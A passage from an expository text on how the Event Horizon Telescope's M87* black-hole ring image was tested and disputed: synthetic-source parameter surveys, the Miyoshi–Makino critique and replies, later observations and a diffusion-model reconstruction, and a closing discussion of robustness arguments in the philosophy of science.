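Each synthetic source had 0.6 janskys of compact emission and another 0.6 in a large, faint jet. *Hybrid Very Long Baseline Interferometry Imaging and Modeling with Themis* (2022) reuses these sources to test a later method. It explains that some were chosen to show whether a method can recover a ring, and the others to show whether it can tell a ring from something else.

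The collaboration picked the sizes so that the visibility amplitudes would resemble those of M87*. The real amplitudes fall steeply on short baselines, nearly vanish at about 3.4 billion wavelengths, recover to around 15% of the compact brightness and nearly vanish again at about 8.3 billion. These near-zeros, called nulls, occur when the source's light falls equally on the bright and dark stripes that a baseline measures.

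A short calculation shows how different shapes can share a null. For a thin ring of diameter d, the first null is at a baseline of 0.77/d wavelengths, with d in radians. For a uniform disk of diameter D it is at 1.22/D. Putting in the sizes gives

ring: 0.77 ÷ (2.13 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁹

disk: 1.22 ÷ (3.39 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁹

So a 44 µas ring and a 70 µas disk produce similar data on baselines up to the first null, and an imaging method has to use the longer baselines to tell them apart. The second null is at 8.2 billion wavelengths for the ring and 6.6 billion for the disk.

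This resemblance makes the test relevant, because settings that work on a source with completely different data might be useless for M87*. It also makes the test hard, because a method is most likely to turn a disk into a ring when the two give similar measurements. However, none of the four sources reproduces all of the M87* data. The ring and the disk look the same when rotated by half a turn, so their closure phases can only be 0 or 180 degrees, while those of M87* take other values.

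The collaboration then made the synthetic data more realistic by using the actual baselines from all four days and adding noise, a random phase at each station for every scan, and amplitude errors that were largest for the Mexican telescope. It did this with the eht-imaging library, which also contains one of the imaging methods under test. As a check, the collaboration simulated the crescent again with separate software that models the weather and the pointing of the dishes. The eht-imaging script reconstructed both versions about equally well.

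### Two filters

A specification is one combination of settings. For eht-imaging, the collaboration tried five values of the compact brightness, three sizes for the starting Gaussian, four levels of extra error and five weights for each of four regularisers, which makes 5 × 3 × 4 × 5⁴ = 37,500 specifications. Ochigame and colleagues explain that the weights were limited to 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 because a finer search would have taken too much computing. The collaboration deliberately included values it expected to work badly.

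Every specification then had to pass two tests. The first checked how well its images fit the real data. The script made an image of M87* for each of the four days, and the collaboration rejected the specification if the misfit in either closure phase or closure amplitude reached 2 on any day.

The second test was recovery of the known sources. To compare a reconstruction X with the true image Y, the collaboration calculated the normalised cross-correlation

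ρ = (1/N) Σ (Xᵢ − ⟨X⟩)(Yᵢ − ⟨Y⟩) / (σ_X σ_Y)

where N is the number of pixels, ⟨X⟩ and ⟨Y⟩ are the mean brightnesses and σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score 0. Because closure phases don't fix the position of the source, the software tried every shift of one image against the other and kept the highest score. The collaboration took the median over the four days, so that the poor coverage of 10 April would not dominate the result.

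The same value of ρ means different things for different shapes, because blurring lowers the score of some of the four sources much faster than that of others. The collaboration therefore converted each score into an equivalent blur. For each source, it blurred the true image with Gaussians of increasing width α and calculated ρ between the blurred and unblurred versions, which gave a curve of ρ against α. It then found each reconstruction's ρ on the curve for its source and read off α. For the crescent, a ρ of 0.982 corresponds to an α of 8.6 µas, so the reconstruction resembles the true image about as closely as an 8.6 µas blur of it does.

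A specification passed if its α, averaged over the four sources, was below the array's resolution of about 25 µas. The specifications that passed both tests form the Top Set. For each pipeline, the collaboration called the specification with the lowest average blur "fiducial" and used it for that pipeline's main images of M87*.

| | DIFMAP | eht-imaging | SMILI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specifications tried | 1,008 | 37,500 | 10,800 |
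| Specifications in the Top Set | 30 (3.0%) | 1,572 (4.2%) | 529 (4.9%) |
| Extra error allowed in the fit test | 10% | None | None |
| Blur of the fiducial images, ring (µas) | 19.4 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Crescent | 19.0 | 9.3 | 10.6 |
| Disk | 18.5 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| Double | 19.8 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

The collaboration blurred DIFMAP's images by 20 µas before comparing them with the true images, so DIFMAP's scores are all close to 20 µas. This left a margin of only about 5 µas below the 25 µas limit.

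### The allowance for DIFMAP

DIFMAP faced an easier fit test than the other two pipelines because the collaboration added 10% of each visibility to its error, in quadrature, before calculating DIFMAP's misfit. For a visibility of 100 millijanskys, this raises the typical error on an ALMA baseline from 0.7 to about 10 millijanskys, so the same difference between image and data adds about 1/200 as much to the misfit. On other baselines, the error rises from 7 to about 12 millijanskys, and the same difference adds about a third as much.

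The collaboration gives two reasons for the allowance. DIFMAP worked from 10-second averages, while the test used averages over whole scans. DIFMAP was also set to give ALMA's measurements less weight, so it was not meant to match them to their full precision.

These are reasonable explanations, but the allowance has a large effect. For DIFMAP's fiducial image of 5 April, the closure phase misfit was 6.03 without the allowance and 0.85 with it, so even DIFMAP's best specification would have failed the standard for the RML scripts. The RML images therefore fit the data to within roughly the noise, while the CLEAN images fit it only loosely. Their agreement is still useful evidence for a feature as large as the ring, but it is weaker evidence for fine detail.

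### Which assumptions survived

The Top Sets vary some assumptions much more than others. In eht-imaging, TV weights of 0, 1 and 10 each account for about a third of the surviving specifications, so the weight hardly mattered within that range. By contrast, every surviving specification included the entropy term, which favours similarity to a round Gaussian, and 92% gave it a weight of 100. Every surviving SMILI specification used its soft mask, and no DIFMAP specification survived with a mask 40, 50 or 100 µas wide. The 40 and 50 µas masks were too narrow to hold the 70 µas disk, so the choice of test sources partly determined which masks could pass.

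This limits what one pipeline can show alone. If the ring appears throughout the eht-imaging Top Set, it doesn't depend on the exact TV weight, but all those images also used the Gaussian prior. Ochigame and colleagues note that this could be called a heavy-handed assumption about the shape of the source. One defence is that CLEAN has no Gaussian prior but also produced a round shape. Another is that a Gaussian is brightest at its centre, so the prior works against a dark centre.

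The assumed compact brightness also varied within the Top Sets, and every value the collaboration tried survived in each pipeline. But all four synthetic sources had a compact brightness of exactly 0.6 janskys, and the true value for M87* is unknown. The best settings for DIFMAP and SMILI assumed 0.5, even though they were selected using sources with 0.6. The surveys therefore don't systematically cover the uncertainty from an unknown brightness. The collaboration examined that uncertainty separately by changing the assumed brightness and leaving the other settings at their fiducial values.

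### Did the selection favour rings?

The ranking averages over all four test sources, two of which are rings of some kind, so it favors settings that do well on rings. The table gives some grounds for concern, since the best eht-imaging settings recovered the ring with an equivalent blur of 9.4 µas but the disk with 18.0 µas.

The collaboration tested for this by leaving out one source at a time. For the disk, it chose the settings again using only the ring, the crescent and the double, then applied them to the disk data. If those settings produced rings whatever the data, the disk should have appeared with a hole. All three pipelines recovered a disk that did not resemble any of the other sources. Doboszewski and Elder count results like this as discriminant validation, which is evidence that the methods give different answers for different sources. Without it, the three pipelines could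 have agreed on M87* because they all turn any data into a ring.

The test is less informative when the ring is left out, because the crescent has nearly the same shape and is still used to choose the settings. The collaboration left out only one source at a time. A harder test would leave out both the ring and the crescent and choose the settings using only the disk and the double.

The collaboration also tried a more realistic source, a snapshot from a computer simulation of hot, magnetised gas around a black hole. This source played no part in choosing the settings, and it contains finer detail than any of the four simple shapes. The bright ring in the simulation was 35.5 µas across. The collaboration ran the fiducial scripts on it exactly as it had for M87*. The two RML pipelines gave a diameter of 38 ± 2 µas. With DIFMAP's usual 20 µas blur, the images had no prominent ring, and the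 measured diameter was 26 ± 20 µas. With a 10 µas blur, the diameter was 37 ± 11 µas.

DIFMAP's failure is a weakness, because it can hide a ring that exists. But it also makes DIFMAP's ring in M87* harder to dismiss as an artefact, because with the same settings and blur, the script did not produce a clear ring even for a source that had one.

### Why a Top Set is not a probability distribution

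The collaboration warns that its Top Sets are not samples from a posterior distribution, which gives each possible image a probability based on the data and the stated priors. This is because the surveys used a coarse grid and did not explore every choice in the imaging process. If nine-tenths of the images in a posterior sample had a bright spot at some point on the ring, the spot would be 90% likely to be real, but the same share of a Top Set does not justify that conclusion.

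The counts in a Top Set depend on the choice of parameter grid. In the eht-imaging survey, l1 weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100 each account for between 22 and 24% of the survivors. If the collaboration had tried only one of those four weights and left out 1,000, the Top Set would have shrunk to about a quarter of its size, even though M87* was the same. Pooling the three pipelines would have the same problem. Together they have 2,131 surviving specifications, and 74% of them come from eht-imaging, mainly because its survey was so much larger. It has 52 times as many survivors as DIFMAP, but that doesn't make its images 52 times more probable. A specification that barely passed also counts as much as the best one.

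The spread within a Top Set can also be too small. For example, both RML scripts kept their field of view at 128 µas, so no Top Set can show the effect of changing it. Doboszewski and Elder say that whether the survey explored enough values has to be judged separately for each parameter. Ochigame and colleagues add that finer tuning than the steps of ten might have changed the results. They computed the images for all 37,500 eht-imaging combinations and put them online, so readers can also see the rejected ones. They still consider the limited variation among the EHT's images more valuable evidence than the single picture it published.

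Estimating probabilities takes a different kind of method. The Themis software, for example, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws candidate images in proportion to their probability under a stated model and priors. *Hybrid Very Long Baseline Interferometry Imaging and Modeling with Themis* reports tests of the software on the same synthetic data for all four shapes and the simulated black hole. The tests use the same equivalent blur, so Themis's accuracy can be compared directly with that of the three scripts.

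## Outside reanalyses and the dispute over the ring

The collaboration released its calibrated M87* data, so other groups could make their own images, and several found a ring. In *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) instead found a bright core with knots and a jet, and concluded that the ring is an artefact of the collaboration's analysis.

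The dispute matters here because the critics changed an assumption that the collaboration's surveys had hardly varied. All three scripts kept the light inside an area at most 128 µas across, while Miyoshi and colleagues allowed it to be almost anywhere.

### A core with knots in place of a ring

The critics used hybrid mapping, another name for alternating CLEAN with self-calibration. They started with a single point of light as their model and solved for the station phases that brought the data closest to it. They then ran CLEAN on the corrected data and looked for the second-brightest feature to guide the next round. They solved for new phases for every 9 seconds of data because they estimated that the signal stayed coherent for only about 27 seconds on average. They also pooled data from two or all four nights to gain sensitivity.

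Their final images show a core and a knot about 33 µas apart, in an arrangement that changes over time, and another feature about 83 µas to the west. Fainter emission follows the jet for a few milliarcseconds (thousands of µas). NAOJ (2022), the Japanese national observatory where Miyoshi works, describes the knots as apparently part of the jet. Astronomers have imaged M87's jet many times at lower frequencies, so a picture that includes it has some appeal.

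The critics' field of view was about a hundred times wider than the collaboration's. They justify this by calculating how far from the centre the data still carry information. The released data are averaged over a wide band of frequencies into one channel, which weakens any source away from the centre. However, a source 5 milliarcseconds out keeps about 50% of its peak, and one 20 milliarcseconds out keeps about 14%.

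That argument shows that the array could respond to light that far out, but not that it could locate the light. A field 128 µas wide holds about 41 independent details at a resolution of 20 µas. A field a hundred times wider holds about 410,000, but the array collected at most 720 distinct samples over the four nights. The choice of image then depends almost entirely on CLEAN's bias toward a few bright points.

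### Could the array itself make a ring?

Miyoshi and colleagues noticed that the ring's diameter, 42 µas, matches the distance from the central peak of the dirty beam to its first sidelobe. They trace this match to a gap in the measurements. A pair of telescopes measures stripes 40 µas apart when its baseline is about 5.2 billion wavelengths long, and Miyoshi and colleagues report that the array lacks baselines of that length. A method that has to guess the missing measurements could add structure on the 40 µas scale, and a narrow field of view would force that structure into a ring around the centre.

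The mechanism is plausible, since CLEAN also put light in a pixel of the four-pixel sky whose brightness only a sidelobe had raised. The critics also report that simulated data on a single point can produce a similar ring, and that the rings are very sensitive to the field of view.

The point-source result comes from a null model, a source with no ring. It shows that a ring can be an artefact, but it is weaker evidence that the M87* ring is one. A point source has the same visibility amplitude on every baseline, while the amplitudes of M87* nearly vanish at 3.4 billion wavelengths. To explain the published images as artefacts, one would need a ringless source that produces data resembling those from M87* and appears as a ring under settings that passed the collaboration's filters.

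The collaboration's double source comes fairly close to that test. Its two blobs were 32 µas apart, almost the same distance as the critics' core and knot. Two equal points a distance s apart cancel on baselines of 1/(2s) wavelengths along the line joining them, so for the core and knot the first null would be at

1 ÷ (2 × 1.60 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁹

if they were equally bright. That is close to the null in the M87* data, and only baselines in other directions can separate such a pair from a ring. All three scripts recovered the double as a double.

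But the double had nothing like the western feature. A mask 80 µas wide cannot hold two features 83 µas apart, so DIFMAP could not have produced the critics' image with such a mask even if that image were correct. The RML scripts' 128 µas field could hold both features, but SMILI's soft mask, for example, would have penalised them heavily.

The critics also point to brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfectly black object would glow as brightly as the source. They read a peak of about 6 billion kelvin from the collaboration's images, while earlier observations at the same frequency gave 12 to 14 billion. They suspect that poor calibration lost some of the signal. This is not a strong argument against the ring, because blurring an image lowers its peak, and the critics concede that the source may have changed in brightness.

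They also complain about the released data. In all 51,119 pairs they checked, the columns for the two polarisations hold the same numbers. The collaboration's documentation explains that both columns contain an estimate of total intensity, but the critics reply that outsiders then cannot check the corrections made before the release. They found slow phase drifts at four stations as well, which they took as a sign of incomplete calibration. Station errors of that kind cancel in closure quantities, and the collaboration also recovered a ring using closure quantities alone. The complaint about access is harder to answer, because every outside analysis of the released files depends on the processing done before release.

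### The collaboration's reply and the rejoinder

On 14 June 2022 the collaboration posted a reply on its website, accusing the critics of "a flawed understanding of EHTC data and its methods" without specifying the flaw. It wrote that a ring appears under a broad range of assumptions, including about the field of view, and that the data do not constrain the large-scale jet. It also cited four independent analyses that had recovered the ring, by Arras and colleagues, Carilli and Thyagarajan, Lockhart and Gralla, and Patel and colleagues.

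The critics responded in August with *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (Miyoshi, Kato and Makino, 2022). They argue that three of the four reanalyses were not independent and that the fourth supports their position. The right-hand column of the table follows their account.

| Analysis | What it varied | What it left fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arras and colleagues | Reconstructed the source in time and frequency as well as in space | Essentially the collaboration's method |
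| Carilli and Thyagarajan | The starting model for hybrid mapping | CLEAN with self-calibration |
| Lockhart and Gralla | The statistical treatment of closure quantities | A ring as the starting point |
| Patel and colleagues | The people running the analysis | The collaboration's own software |

The critics are right that the work of Patel and colleagues can catch a mistake in running the software but not a bad assumption built into it. They are also right that an analysis that starts from a ring can measure the ring's width but gives little evidence about whether the ring exists. Their verdict on Arras and colleagues seems too harsh, since that analysis let the source change over time, while the three scripts assumed it stayed fixed within each night.

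Both sides claim support from Carilli and Thyagarajan's hybrid mapping study, in which only two of the five starting models, the ring and the disk, led to a ring. The critics say the image produced by starting from a point closely resembles their own. When the critics themselves started from the collaboration's ring, they got a result close to Carilli and Thyagarajan's ring.

The two groups therefore agree that when hybrid mapping is applied to these data, the starting model largely determines the resulting image. This weakens both the collaboration's use of the study as confirmation and the critics' own case, since their core and knots came from starting with a point, which is no more neutral than a disk.

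The critics have the stronger argument about field of view in the 2019 surveys. They note that the accepted DIFMAP masks in the collaboration's published comparison were only 60, 70 or 80 µas wide, a narrow range. The collaboration had said that CLEAN with a wide mask adds large-scale features that the data poorly constrain. The critics respond that if an image with such features can fit data from a compact source, then a compact image can also fit data from a source that has them.

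This is the I and I + Z problem again, and for faint, spread-out light the argument holds. For bright knots, it holds only if the array's baselines do not respond to them, and the collaboration had argued that they do. The critics replied that nobody had published a simulation to prove it, and reasonably asked the collaboration to try sources with compact components spread over a larger area.

Miyoshi's team published another paper in 2024, comparing their M87 result with images from the Global mm-VLBI Array, which observes the galaxy at 86 GHz rather than the EHT's 230 GHz. The team has also disputed the EHT's ring image of Sagittarius A*, at the centre of our own galaxy. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *First picture of Milky Way black hole 'may not be accurate'*, their reanalysis gives an elongated disk that is brighter on its eastern side.

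### New observations and more algorithms

All of these groups were arguing over the same four nights of data from 2017. If gaps between baselines created the ring, a different set of gaps should change it, so observations with additional telescopes are a better test than another analysis of the same data.

The Greenland Telescope joined the array in 2018. Caltech's *new data same great appearance for m87* reports that the ring was the same size that year as in 2017, but its brightest part had moved about 30 degrees counterclockwise. In the same release, Katie Bouman, now at Caltech, who built the website for the imaging challenges, says that reaching the same conclusion with a new dataset is "a totally different thing" from reproducing the 2017 picture. JIVE's *Out in A&A* describes the addition of Kitt Peak in Arizona and NOEMA in France in 2021. In September 2025 the collaboration published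 a comparison of 2017, 2018 and 2021, which again found a ring in each year.

This is hard to reconcile with the sidelobe explanation. The critics' argument relied on a match between the ring's diameter and one particular dirty beam, but the diameter has hardly changed even though the beam has. The explanation can't be ruled out, because most of the original sites were still in the array and some of the old gaps remained.

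For the 2018 data, the collaboration also ran two Bayesian programs, Themis and Comrade, alongside the original three, and tested all five on seven simple shapes and a simulated black hole. For the 2021 data, it added another CLEAN-based program and two more RML programs.

Tiede and colleagues extended the Bayesian approach in November 2025 with hierarchical imaging. A hierarchical model estimates the strength of the prior together with the image, rather than taking a regulariser's weight from a grid. The uncertainty in the image then includes some of the uncertainty about the prior, which a Top Set indicates only roughly. The researcher still has to choose the kind of prior and the field of view.

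### A reconstruction from closure invariants

The most direct answer to the critics came from outside the collaboration, in a reconstruction that Lai and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2026. They used a different algorithm and fields of view 128, 225 and 450 µas wide, and found a ring with a diameter of 42.2 ± 1.5 µas, averaged over eight nights from 2017, 2018 and 2021.

Their data are closure invariants, a newer way of combining visibilities so that station errors cancel. Take telescope 1 as a reference and form a triangle with telescopes 2 and 3. With g for the station errors and 𝒱 for the true visibilities, as before,

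V₁₂V₃₁ / V₂₃* = |g₁|² 𝒱₁₂𝒱₃₁ / 𝒱₂₃*

The errors of telescopes 2 and 3 cancel, leaving the factor |g₁|². This factor is the same for every triangle that includes telescope 1, so dividing all the results by their overall size removes it. Seven stations give 15 such triangles, or 30 real numbers, and the division leaves 29 independent ones. These carry the same information as the 29 independent closure quantities, so the invariants add nothing new about M87*. Their advantage is that analysts don't have to choose how to weight phases relative to amplitudes.

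The algorithm, GenDIReCT, uses closure invariants to guide a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into plausible images. For each reconstruction, it generates 4,096 candidates, and another network condenses them into one image that fits the data. Lai and colleagues repeated this about 300 times for each dataset and took the median brightness of each pixel.

Most of the training images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The rest were simple shapes: Gaussians, disks, ellipses, rings, and rings whose brightness varies around the edge. Nouwen (2026), in *Nieuwe CSIRO-techniek bevestigt iconische afbeelding van het zwarte gat M87**, quotes Lai as saying that the model had no idea what a black hole should look like, which is hard to reconcile with the lopsided rings in the training set. The researchers recognized this problem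 and retrained the models without any of the geometric shapes. The resulting images did not change significantly, which is much better evidence than Lai's remark.

**Sources without rings.** *Conditional Image Diffusion with Interferometric Closure Invariants* (Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's earlier tests of the method on real EHT data for two other galaxies. For the quasar 3C 279, the method produced a core and a jet, 98% similar to the collaboration's image. For Centaurus A, it produced a jet with bright edges, 91% similar. So the method doesn't turn everything into a ring. However, the collaboration's images are themselves reconstructions, and the true image is known only for synthetic data. In tests on synthetic data, similarity to the true image stayed above 90% even when the data were noisier than those for M87*. The most relevant test would have been on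 a source like the critics' core and knots, but the *Nature* paper doesn't report one.

The researchers fixed each model before running it on the real M87* data and did not alter it afterwards. This is closer to blind analysis in particle physics than the EHT's team stage was, although everyone involved had already seen the EHT's picture.

The wider fields matter most for the dispute because, according to Lai and colleagues, the critics' work suggests that a single elongated bright spot fits better than a ring once the field is more than 120 µas across. A field of 225 or 450 µas is wide enough to include a feature 83 µas from the core. The ring appeared in all three fields at nearly the same size on the best night of each year, but it was sometimes less clear on poorer nights. The critics had demonstrated the effect of field of view with data from 5 April 2017, and Lai and colleagues suggest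 that the sparseness of those data may explain it.

To find minority results that a median could hide, they also sorted the reconstructions into groups of similar images. On the best nights, the groups differed mainly in the faint light around the ring. No group without a ring was larger or fit the data better than those with one. The most doubtful night was 25 April 2018, when the Mexican telescope's data were missing.

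### Is there really no built-in assumption?

Lai and colleagues describe their method as "free from prescriptive morphological priors", but they disclose several other assumptions. One online summary makes the broader claim that the method uses "no built-in assumption about what the source should look like".

The network learns from the training photographs that brightness is positive and usually varies smoothly. The paper calls this an implicit statistical prior, and calls the field of view an indirect prior on the size of the source. The team started from the collaboration's calibrated data and followed its practice of rescaling the shortest baselines to remove extended light. They checked that the rescaling did not affect the shape, but both analyses still share that step. It is fair to say that nobody wrote a preference for a ring, or for a 40 µas source, into the method.

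According to Nouwen, Lai also calls the result the first truly independent validation of the EHT image. Its algorithm differs more from the collaboration's than most do. But the team includes Thyagarajan, who co-wrote one of the four studies that the collaboration had already counted as independent in 2022.

The paper includes a second analysis, which fits a crescent and extra Gaussians directly to the closure invariants. The researchers say this "entirely different method" also validated the structure, in an article reproduced by Slashdot's *Iconic First Image of Black Hole Holds Up To Scrutiny* (2026). That claim is too strong because the fit assumes a crescent. It can measure a ring but is a poor test of whether there is one. It is more useful for finding out which of the ring's properties depend on the method. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from GenDIReCT and the second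 from the crescent fit.

| Night | Diameter (µas) | Width (µas) | Direction of bright side (degrees) | Centre brightness ÷ ring brightness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 April 2017 | 43.1 / 40.9 | 14 / 5.2 | 148 / 87 | 0.032 / 0.12 |
| 11 April 2017 | 43.3 / 43.0 | 16 / 6.1 | 167 / 168 | 0.037 / 0.18 |
| 21 April 2018 | 42.7 / 43.4 | 11 / 5.8 | 205 / 204 | 0.004 / 0.12 |
| 18 April 2021 | 39.9 / 42.7 | 12 / 8.1 | 197 / 196 | 0.004 / 0.17 |

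The diameters agree to within 3 µas. The direction of the bright side agrees almost perfectly on the best night of each year but differs by 61 degrees on 6 April 2017. The widths differ by a factor of up to nearly three, and the central brightness by a factor of about 40 in 2021. Lai and colleagues conclude that the width and central brightness probably do not reflect properties of the source.

### Bright spots that move with the method

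Makino was not persuaded, according to 李 (2026) in *标志性首张黑洞照片经得起检验*, a report for *China Science Daily*. He objected that the brighter spots around the ring change position from one reconstruction method to another, which he argued is hard to explain if both methods are mathematically sound. Thyagarajan replied that different priors can give slightly different results, but that the ring still appears.

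Thyagarajan's reply is right about the ring. Two sound methods can agree on what the data determine and still disagree about anything the data leave open, as CLEAN and entropy did about the third pixel of the four-pixel sky. Moving spots are therefore expected when the data are incomplete. But Makino's observation is evidence against interpreting the spots as physical features, such as a clump of hot gas at a particular place on the ring.

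### What remains in dispute

The ring now appears in images made without the collaboration's software, a 40 µas starting image or a field of view 128 µas wide, and its diameter has remained consistent when the array changed. For fields up to 450 µas, these results rebut the 2022 paper's main claim, that a narrow field and one set of gaps in the array's coverage had created the ring. The critics used a field many times wider, and there is too little data for any method to image a field that size without relying very heavily on its priors.

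The critics had a point about the jet. JIVE's *New EHT research enables probing the jet base* (2026) reports that the ring alone cannot account for all the emission the array measured on larger scales in 2021. A compact feature outside the ring best explains the rest, and its position matches the southern part of the jet at 86 GHz. But the jet is still too faint to image at the EHT's frequency. The finding supports the critics' belief that a picture with only a ring is incomplete, but it does not support their picture of the core.

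The simulation they asked for in 2022 would still be worth doing. Someone could generate synthetic data for the actual baselines, treating the critics' image as the true source, and run the collaboration's scripts and GenDIReCT on it. If any of them returned a 42 µas ring, the ring in M87* would be in doubt again. If they all returned a core with knots, it would be very hard to keep arguing that the imaging produced the ring.

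## Judging whether agreement is evidence

The EHT collaboration and its critics could not agree on how much the outside reanalyses of M87* proved, largely because they disagreed about which reanalyses were independent. Philosophers of science have studied this problem for decades under the name "robustness". A result is robust if it stays the same when researchers change the methods or assumptions behind it. Whether robustness is a reason to believe the result depends on why the methods agree.

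### Levins and the intersection of lies

The idea became well known through population biology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) pointed out that a faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore simplify, but they often can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins's remedy, which he summarized as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," was to use several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If they all give similar results, the results probably don't depend on the details of any one model.

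One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. Three models supported it. The first allowed only two kinds of environment and fixed the shape of each organism's tolerance curve. The second allowed a continuous range of environments and did not fix the shape. Both ignored genetics, so Levins added a third model with one gene that had two variants.

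Levins also gave an example that fails. The standard equation for population growth is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r is its growth rate and K is the number that the environment can support. If K fluctuates, a high r makes the average population smaller, because the population also crashes faster when K falls. But suppose predators remove a fraction p of the population per unit of time. With K held constant, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger when r is larger. The original result depended on leaving out the predators.

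The philosopher William Wimsatt later turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure, as Gueguen recounts in *On Robustness in Cosmological Simulations*. Researchers analyse a problem in several independent ways, look for what stays the same, work out how far the agreement extends, and explain any exceptions. The EHT collaboration gave an example of this last step when it traced most of the disagreement between CLEAN and RML about the ring's width to the blur on the CLEAN images.

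### Strength, security and false agreement

Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from the security of the claim to have it. Strength is how well the data support a hypothesis if the assumptions behind the analysis are right. Security is how well the claim holds up if one of those assumptions is wrong. Staley leaves open whether agreement between methods makes evidence stronger, but argues that it can make the claim more secure.

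Staley compares this to an engineer who has more material than a bridge needs and can use it to reinforce the existing pilings or build extra ones. Similarly, a second analysis can support the assumptions of the first or serve as a backup if the first fails. Researchers can also pool the two results into one stronger claim, but then they can't use the agreement as evidence that the claim is that strong, because the pooled result is only right if the assumptions of both analyses hold.

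Agreement can also be very weak evidence. Suppose two particle detectors of different designs are placed so that a particle passing through one almost certainly passes through the other. Both give a signal, but the second is so noisy that it has a 50% chance of giving one even when there is no particle. Staley calls this spurious convergence and says it has no evidential value, which is slightly too strong. If the noisy detector nearly always responds to a real particle, its signal still favours a particle by about 2 to 1.

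Now suppose that both detectors work well but rely on the same shielding to keep out other radiation. If some gets through, both detectors respond to it, and their results agree even though no particle is there. Staley calls this a failure of independence. Researchers can expose both problems through discriminant validation, which involves keeping the particles away and counting how often the detectors still respond together.

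Staley's main example resembles the EHT more closely, because several algorithms analysed one set of data. In 1994 the CDF collaboration at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, announced evidence for the top quark. Top quarks nearly always produce a b quark when they decay, and separate groups within CDF had written three algorithms for recognising b quarks. The main algorithm selected six events, five of which were also selected by at least one of the other two.

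When the main algorithm made a mistake in a CDF control sample, at least one of the others repeated it about 20% of the time. In simulated top quark decays, at least one of the others agreed with the main algorithm about 75% of the time. Assuming the six events are independent, the chance of at least five agreements is about 0.16% if all six were mistakes and about 53% if all six were real b quarks. The agreement therefore favours six real b quarks over six mistakes by more than 300 to 1.

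Even these algorithms shared some errors. When the main algorithm made a mistake, both of the others made it too about 3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 1% at most. The overlap did little harm because CDF had measured it.

The EHT has no comparable measurement. Only two of its four test shapes, the disk and the double, had no ring. A flaw shared by all three pipelines that turned 30% of ringless sources into rings would go unnoticed in both tests about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The snowman from the imaging challenges and the images of other galaxies make such a flaw less likely, but they are too few to give a reliable error rate.

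### Making a claim weaker and safer

Doboszewski and Elder argue that the case for the M87* ring has the structure Staley describes. The agreement between teams, scripts and nights makes the claim more secure, and the tests on different shapes provide discriminant validation. They also identify another strategy in the EHT's work, which is to weaken a conclusion until it no longer depends on the doubtful assumptions. Staley (2008) lists this strategy alongside the use of several tests in *Securing Scientific Evidence*.

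When the collaboration prepared its final images, it blurred the two RML images to match the lower resolution of the CLEAN image, then averaged all three. Doboszewski and Elder compare the blurring to reporting a measurement with larger error bars. The collaboration gave up fine detail that only some of the pipelines supported, and what remained was more trustworthy.

The similarity of the three blurred images is not additional evidence for the ring, because blurring makes any images more alike. Enough blurring would make a ring and a disk look the same. If the three images are averaged instead, a bright spot that appears in only one of them remains at a third of its brightness, and a reader can't distinguish it from a faint spot that appears in all three. The collaboration's upper limit on the brightness at the centre of the ring is a better example of a weakened claim, because it is compatible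 with all three pipelines and doesn't hide their disagreement.

Weakening a claim also has a downside. In *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues warn that a strong emphasis on robustness can make researchers miss real features that are only just above the noise. They accept that the first M87* images may have left out real structure outside the ring. Later evidence for emission near the base of the jet suggests the worry was reasonable.

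### If at most one model is right

Some philosophers doubt that agreement between models is evidence at all. Doboszewski and Elder discuss a 1991 paper by Nancy Cartwright, who accepts that agreement between experiments that work in different ways is evidence, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if several unrelated methods all gave the same wrong answer. But she thinks models are different, because they are often rival descriptions of the same thing and at most one of them can be correct. Using several models is then like using several instruments when at most one of them works. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made a similar objection in 1993, arguing that we can rely on a prediction shared by several models only if we know that one of the models is true.

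Galina Weinstein applied Cartwright's argument to the EHT in 2020. A fourth pipeline might produce an image with no shadow (dark centre). If that pipeline were the correct one, Weinstein argued, we would learn nothing from the agreement of the other three.

Agreement between models is evidence for a result if the models are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. Orzack and Sober are right that agreement between false models doesn't guarantee anything, but it can still be evidence. Three clocks that are each a few minutes off are all wrong, but if they all show about noon, it is probably about noon. In *The Unity of Robustness*, Dethier defends a general version of this view, on which the same factors determine how strongly a result is confirmed by agreement between models or between experiments.

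Doboszewski and Elder's second reply is specific to the EHT. They argue that an imaging algorithm is an instrument, not a model of M87*. The same algorithm can reconstruct a ring, a disk or a snowman, so it can't be a true or false description of any of them. They quote Katie Bouman's remark that the algorithms are "a part of the telescope". Astronomers can find out whether an instrument is reliable by trying it on many known sources.

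I think this is a good answer to Weinstein, because it provides a way to judge the fourth pipeline.

Astronomers can test an imaging algorithm as they would an instrument, by running it on synthetic data and checking whether it recovers the known sources. They can test a pipeline that finds no ring, such as the one Miyoshi and colleagues used, in the same way. But treating an algorithm as an instrument doesn't remove its assumptions. CLEAN's bias toward points and the RML scripts' bias toward smoothness are still rough guesses about the source, and an algorithm that succeeds on compact test sources may still fail on a source with bright structure farther out.

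The three scripts also shared more than the one assumption that Doboszewski and Elder acknowledge. That assumption, the total brightness of a compact region about 100 µas across, combines an assumption about how much light there is with one about where it can be, and the critics dispute the latter. The collaboration also used the same four synthetic sources to choose the settings for all three scripts. Still, CLEAN and RML differ enough to make a shared numerical error unlikely.

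### What one shared flaw does to the odds

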